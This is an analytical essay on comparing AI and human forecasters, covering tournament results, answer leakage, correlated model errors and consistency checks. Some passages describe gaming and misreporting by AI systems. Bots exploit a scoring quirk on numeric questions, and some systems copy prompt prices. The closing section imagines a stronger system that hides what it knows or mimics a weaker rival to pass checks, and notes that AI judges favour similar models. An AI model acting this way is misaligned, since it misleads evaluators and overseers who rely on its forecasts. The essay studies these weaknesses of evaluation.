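*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row. The average is closer to zero than in spring, but the interval is wider, so either side could still be several points better.

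In spring the professionals led by an average of 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions. Adding up those points gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1 in their favour, well short of 20 to 1. The bots led by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of questions over the whole tournament, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

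The result also depends on which bots are compared with the humans. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and the four best individual forecasters were all professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every bot.

The two sides worked under slightly different conditions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, so they could use news that a professional who had forecast earlier might have missed. Some bots also gained points on numeric questions by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which people drawing a curve on a screen could not easily do. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

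If scores vary as much as they did in spring, it would take about 840 questions for a true gap of 1.25 points to reach two standard errors, more than eight times as many as the spring tournament had. Even that many would be enough only if the questions were independent. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions when it ranks the bots, but gives every question full weight when it compares bots with professionals.

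### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to Alexander, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August, with the Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot led with 661 points, and the best human had 621.

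These standings come from de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but cautions that the Cup is more like an exhibition than a strict head-to-head contest. Luck has a large effect on rankings based on fifty questions. When Alexander checked partway through the summer, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

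### What an AI system can copy

ForecastBench's market questions include the market price from ten days before forecasts were due, so an AI system can get a respectable score without forecasting anything. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the August index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own models with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 points a forecaster gets for always saying 50%. They scored 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A close match doesn't prove that a system copied, since an independent forecaster may reach the same number, and systems with search tools can look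 up newer prices.

The superforecasters had the market price too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both sides therefore started from the same information. This makes the comparison fairer but less revealing, because two forecasters who both stay close to the price will get similar scores even if one knows much more.

Cassi and the superforecasters improved on the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date, which is harder to beat than the older price in the prompt. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, the p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters.

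Dominus defends the uncorrected figures by arguing that other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi beforehand. This argument is strong for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the beginning, but weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already had the top score on many of the same questions.

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots until the tournament is over, so the bots can't copy them directly. Both sides may still consult prediction markets on the same events.

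### When the answer is already out

Questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus are about events that have not happened yet, so the outcome cannot be in any AI system's training data. A backtest uses questions about past events, so the outcome may be in the training data. Even if the model's training ended before the event, a search engine may return a page that someone updated afterwards.

The investment firm Bridgewater presented AIA Forecaster in November 2025. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, it had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of claims like this one, the developers found that 1.65% of search results leaked later information.

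The system's lead of 0.003 over the superforecasters is so small that leaked answers could account for it. A system otherwise exactly as good as the superforecasters would gain that much if leaked pages revealed the answers to 3% of the questions. The developers also tested the system live on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, but they compared it with market prices, not superforecasters, and acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to tell which was more accurate.

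The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market, and the superforecasters beat both. The AI cited market-based trackers as an important source in its explanations, so its tie with the market is unsurprising. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered fewer than fifteen.

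### Whether the two sides know different things

The scores on ForecastBench and Metaculus cannot show whether people and AI are interchangeable or whether each has information the other lacks.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts add information to market prices. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that AIA Forecaster on its own did worse than liquid prediction markets, but that combining its forecast with the latest price beat the price alone. Part of the improvement could come from correcting a badly calibrated price, which would not require new information about the events.

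Cross-calibration could answer the same question for AI and professional forecasters. The figures in this table are invented, and cover 300 yes-or-no questions that both teams answered:

| Bot team's forecast | Professionals' forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 60–80% | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| 60–80% | 20–40% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 20–40% | 60–80% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
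| 20–40% | 20–40% | 100 | 16 | 16% |

Each team is well calibrated when checked alone. Of the 150 events to which the bots gave 60–80%, 109 happened, or 73%, and the same is true of the professionals. But neither team is well calibrated within any row of the table, so each team's forecasts add information to the other's, and a client should pay for both. If the frequencies in the second and third rows were 70% and 30%, the bots' forecasts would match them whenever the teams disagreed, and the professionals would add little.

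A real tournament has too few questions to fill such a table. With the 63 yes-or-no questions from spring 2026, an analyst could instead fit a regression:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the bots' forecast) + c × (log-odds of the professionals' forecast).

If c is clearly above zero, the professionals' forecasts help predict the outcome even when we already have the bots' forecasts. The pairing test that Alur and colleagues used on doctors would serve the same purpose. Either test would probably need several seasons of data, but the bots change from one season to the next.

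ForecastBench has far more questions, but the superforecasters' answers date from 2024. Running a current system on those questions would be a backtest and would risk leakage. A new round of human forecasts solves this problem if the AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

### Beyond short-term questions

A clear win for either the AI or the human forecasters would show that they forecast better on questions like those in the contest, but not that they know the true probabilities, because nobody knows what score those probabilities would get.

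The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will be unable to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people already forecast these events nearly as well as chance allows. If they are right, AI and human forecasters should stay roughly level. The present tie fits that prediction, but we would also see a tie if AI were passing the human level on its way to much better forecasts. Alexander expects the next year or two of results to settle the matter.

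The contests also provide little evidence about forecasts of the distant future. The questions in the spring Metaculus tournament all resolved within about five months. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in 2024, and only 57 had resolved two years later.

Half of the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where the Brier score hardly rewards accuracy. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 2% can expect a score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%.

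Both human and AI forecasters have struggled to predict progress in AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that in summer 2026 leading forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by the end of November. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander describes forecasts that underestimated AI progress year after year. Those errors are not independent, since one mistaken view of how fast AI improves could explain most of them.

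Decision makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these forecasts around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, researchers at the institute still thought AI trailed the best superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

The institute is now testing conditional and causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can replay a saved game many times from the same position, with or without one change. This lets them estimate the true probabilities directly and compare a forecaster's predictions with those estimates instead of with a rival's predictions.

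## AI forecasters against one another

An organiser can test an AI forecaster against a second AI system. This costs far less than hiring superforecasters, and both systems can answer thousands of questions on the same day. But the comparison can expose a mistake only when the two forecasts differ. AI models from different companies are trained on much the same text, so they may often make the same mistakes.

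### A mistake both models make

In the rain example with two clues, suppose two AI models learned from old records that list the barometer but not the wind. Like D, both forecast a 70% chance of rain when the barometer is low and a 30% chance when it is high.

When two AI models learn from the same records and neither accounts for the wind, they can give identical forecasts, with a 70% chance of rain on some days and 30% on the others. The likelihood ratio between them then stays at exactly 1, however long the contest lasts. Cross-calibration groups days by the pair of forecasts and finds only two groups. It rains on 70% of the days in one and 30% in the other, so both models pass. Neither test shows that the wind matters. Adding eight more models trained on the same records would not help, but adding a single forecaster who watched the wind would make all the models fail cross-calibration.

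If both models also exaggerated, forecasting 90% and 10% instead, both would fail cross-calibration, because it rains on only 70% of the days when each forecasts a 90% chance. But the organiser could discover this by checking either model alone.

The theorems about uninformed contestants also assume that the contestants do not coordinate their random choices, and an organiser may be unable to guarantee this for AI systems.

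### How much ten similar forecasters are worth

Suppose each of k forecasts misses the true chance by a random error, and any two errors have correlation ρ. If the errors all have the same variance, averaging the forecasts reduces it as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts would. This is the formula that the organiser used earlier for questions that depend on each other. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6, it gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent forecasters.

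| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.6 even a million forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. A larger panel hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes on similar tasks.

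### How alike the models' mistakes are

Two good models agree on many questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards:

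| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even unrelated models would share more of them than random guessing predicts. But the overlap was greater between models from the same developer, and greater still when both models were accurate. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

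Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes.

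This is a problem for an organiser who hopes to test one strong model against another. But the questions had known answers, and mistakes might overlap less in forecasting.

### Correlation between forecasts

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from different developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the 2026 football World Cup. Each model forecast the chances of a win, a draw and a loss before kickoff in all 104 matches, both with and without web search.

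The average correlation between two models' forecasts was 0.943. Averaging all seven models' forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.005, and none of the 21 comparisons between pairs of models showed a significant difference. The forecasts were so close that, even if one model's forecasts had been the true probabilities, it would have needed roughly 200 matches to lead a typical rival by 20 to 1.

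Similar forecasts can still be accurate, since informed forecasters would agree completely. The best model with web search scored 0.497, almost the same as the bookmakers' 0.498, so the models' forecasts may have been similar because the models had roughly the same information as everyone else.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) instead measures the correlation between the models' errors, using forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise". By the formula, they would be equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters.

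Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Any two cautious forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors are correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. In the original rain example, A knows each day's chance of rain and B always says 50%, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The errors of D, who reads only the barometer, and W, who watches only the wind, have a correlation of 0.81. That is higher than the correlation between Spiro's models, although D and W use separate information.

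For D and W, the formula gives 1.1 independent forecasters. It correctly predicts that averaging their forecasts improves the Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.19. But it doesn't show that using the two clues together, as the profile table does, improves the score to 0.17. So a high correlation between two models' errors, when measured this way, does not prove that the second model is useless as a rival.

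Spiro found that the direction of the errors was better evidence that the models shared a mistake. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The shared part of this error would show up if any one model were compared with the outcomes, but not if the three were only compared with one another.

### What disagreement is worth

The likelihood test needs only some disagreement between the models. An organiser who asks enough questions can compare two models that agree on 95% of them by using the rest.

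Disagreement among the models is also a sign that they may be wrong. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 91% of those. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63% of the time. Unanimity was still much weaker evidence than it seemed, because all nine models were wrong on 9% of the unanimous pairs, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

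In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tried to make forecasts from the disagreement between models. Fifteen models without web search answered 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training ended. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243. It gave an event more than a 50% chance when Gemini Pro's forecast was higher than Claude Haiku's, and less than 50% when Gemini Pro's was lower.

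Part of that improvement came from caution, since the formula never goes below 27% or above 73%. Douven also derived the formula partly from questions he then tested it on. A regression fitted to 160 other questions scored 0.241. This is fairer evidence that the models' differences contain information, but the advantage over always saying 50% is small for a sample of 94 questions.

### Finding a rival that disagrees

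Choosing models from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same developer. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

Combining models with different training may help more. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, allowing several forecasts from the same model. The best team had two from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without Grok 4, the best possible team scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores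 100. Without either GPT-5 or Gemini, the drop was less than 0.1 points. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the others.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work for an AI forecasting company, used the same questions to score 101 possible teams and to choose the best one. They give no confidence intervals, so Grok 4's advantage could be partly luck.

An organiser can also make copies of one model disagree by giving them different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, did this with three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 375 prediction-market questions. All three read the most relevant half of the documents, and each read a separate share of the rest. They then exchanged forecasts and reasons before forecasting again. The method had a Brier score of 0.178, 12–18% better than the strongest of the other methods tested.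 Most of the benefit from discussion disappeared when all three copies read the same documents. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), similarly reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies.

Li and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model. Part of each copy's error comes from the shared documents and part from its own documents. If half of the documents are shared and both kinds cause equally variable errors, the correlation between two copies' errors falls from 1 to 0.5. Three copies are then worth 1.5 independent forecasters. But this assumes that errors from separate documents are independent. If the AI model always overestimates the chance of "yes", all its copies will do so whatever they read.

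In the rain example, if one copy were given the barometer reading and the other the wind direction, they would become D and W, and cross-calibration would show that each had information the other lacked.

Web search may make models' forecasts less independent if every model finds the same page. In the World Cup test, search improved the average Brier score by 0.023, but models with search also mentioned betting markets or odds much more often when explaining their forecasts. Two models that both start from the odds are poor checks on each other.

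### Checks that need no outcomes

A model's own forecasts can also be tested against each other. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. The second answer implies a 40% chance of winning, so the organiser knows before the election that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For an event with forecast a whose opposite has forecast b, the guaranteed profit is

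−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The sum inside the logarithm is the quantity H from Vovk's betting argument, with a and 1 − b as the two rival forecasts. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count any larger profit as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

They then compared the size of the inconsistencies with Brier scores, using forecasters built on eight models. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate:

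| Check | What it requires | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

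Results on the conditional check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the study included few forecasters, and better models may simply do better on both measures. The checks are most attractive for distant events, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028.

A consistent forecaster can still be ignorant. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Forecaster B can pass all ten by treating each day as an independent fair coin flip, which gives a 50% chance of rain today, 25% for rain both today and tomorrow, and 75% for rain on at least one of the two days. Forecaster A would fail by correctly giving rain a 90% chance but, when asked separately, giving a dry day 20%. The checks can show that some of a forecaster's probabilities are wrong, but any set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability will pass.

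Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues corrected forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency and found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other consistency checks.

More recent systems still make inconsistent forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks of the possible outcomes of a single event, such as different thresholds for the price of bitcoin. But systems usually answer related questions separately, and Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found many inconsistencies in the answers of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. Asking a language model to repair the inconsistencies removed them all but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model that they trained on past questions to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts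 removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%. Most of that improvement came from using the reasoning, since the score improved by only 3% without it.

### A stronger system against a weaker one

An organiser may have to test a system that is more capable than any available rival. If the stronger system is informed and reports what it knows, the likelihood test guarantees that this system is unlikely ever to fall far behind any rival, and very likely to lead once their forecasts have differed substantially on enough questions. The organiser doesn't need to understand how the stronger system makes its forecasts, or to know which system is stronger.

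But a forecaster can easily beat a weak rival without reporting everything it knows. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on some days and 10% on others, and A knows which but reports 70% and 30% instead. A still reaches a lead of 20 to 1 over B after about 12 days on average, even though its forecast is 20 points off every day.

A large overall lead can also hide serious errors on one type of question. Suppose one day in ten is a holiday, and on holidays A reverses its forecasts, saying 10% when the chance of rain is 90%. A gains so much on the other days that its lead over B still grows. A also passes cross-calibration with five intervals, because it rains on 82% of A's 90% days. On holidays alone, B leads by 25 to 1 once the likelier outcome has occurred twice. A weak rival can therefore expose a strong system's errors if the organiser tests each type of question separately. The organiser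 should choose the types in advance. If there are ten, the required lead on each should be 200 to 1, as with ten colluding rivals.

If neither system is informed, a win shows only that one gave more probability to what happened. The stronger system may also be able to predict its rival's forecasts, especially if the rival is a public model it can run. It could then pass cross-calibration without being informed, as Feinberg and Stewart showed. A weak rival does little to prevent this unless its method or some of its information stays secret.

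The weaker system's answers are also a poor substitute for outcomes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' tests, the marks were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. If an organiser let a weaker model decide which forecasts were right, the stronger system would therefore tend to lose marks for correct forecasts on questions the weaker model got wrong.
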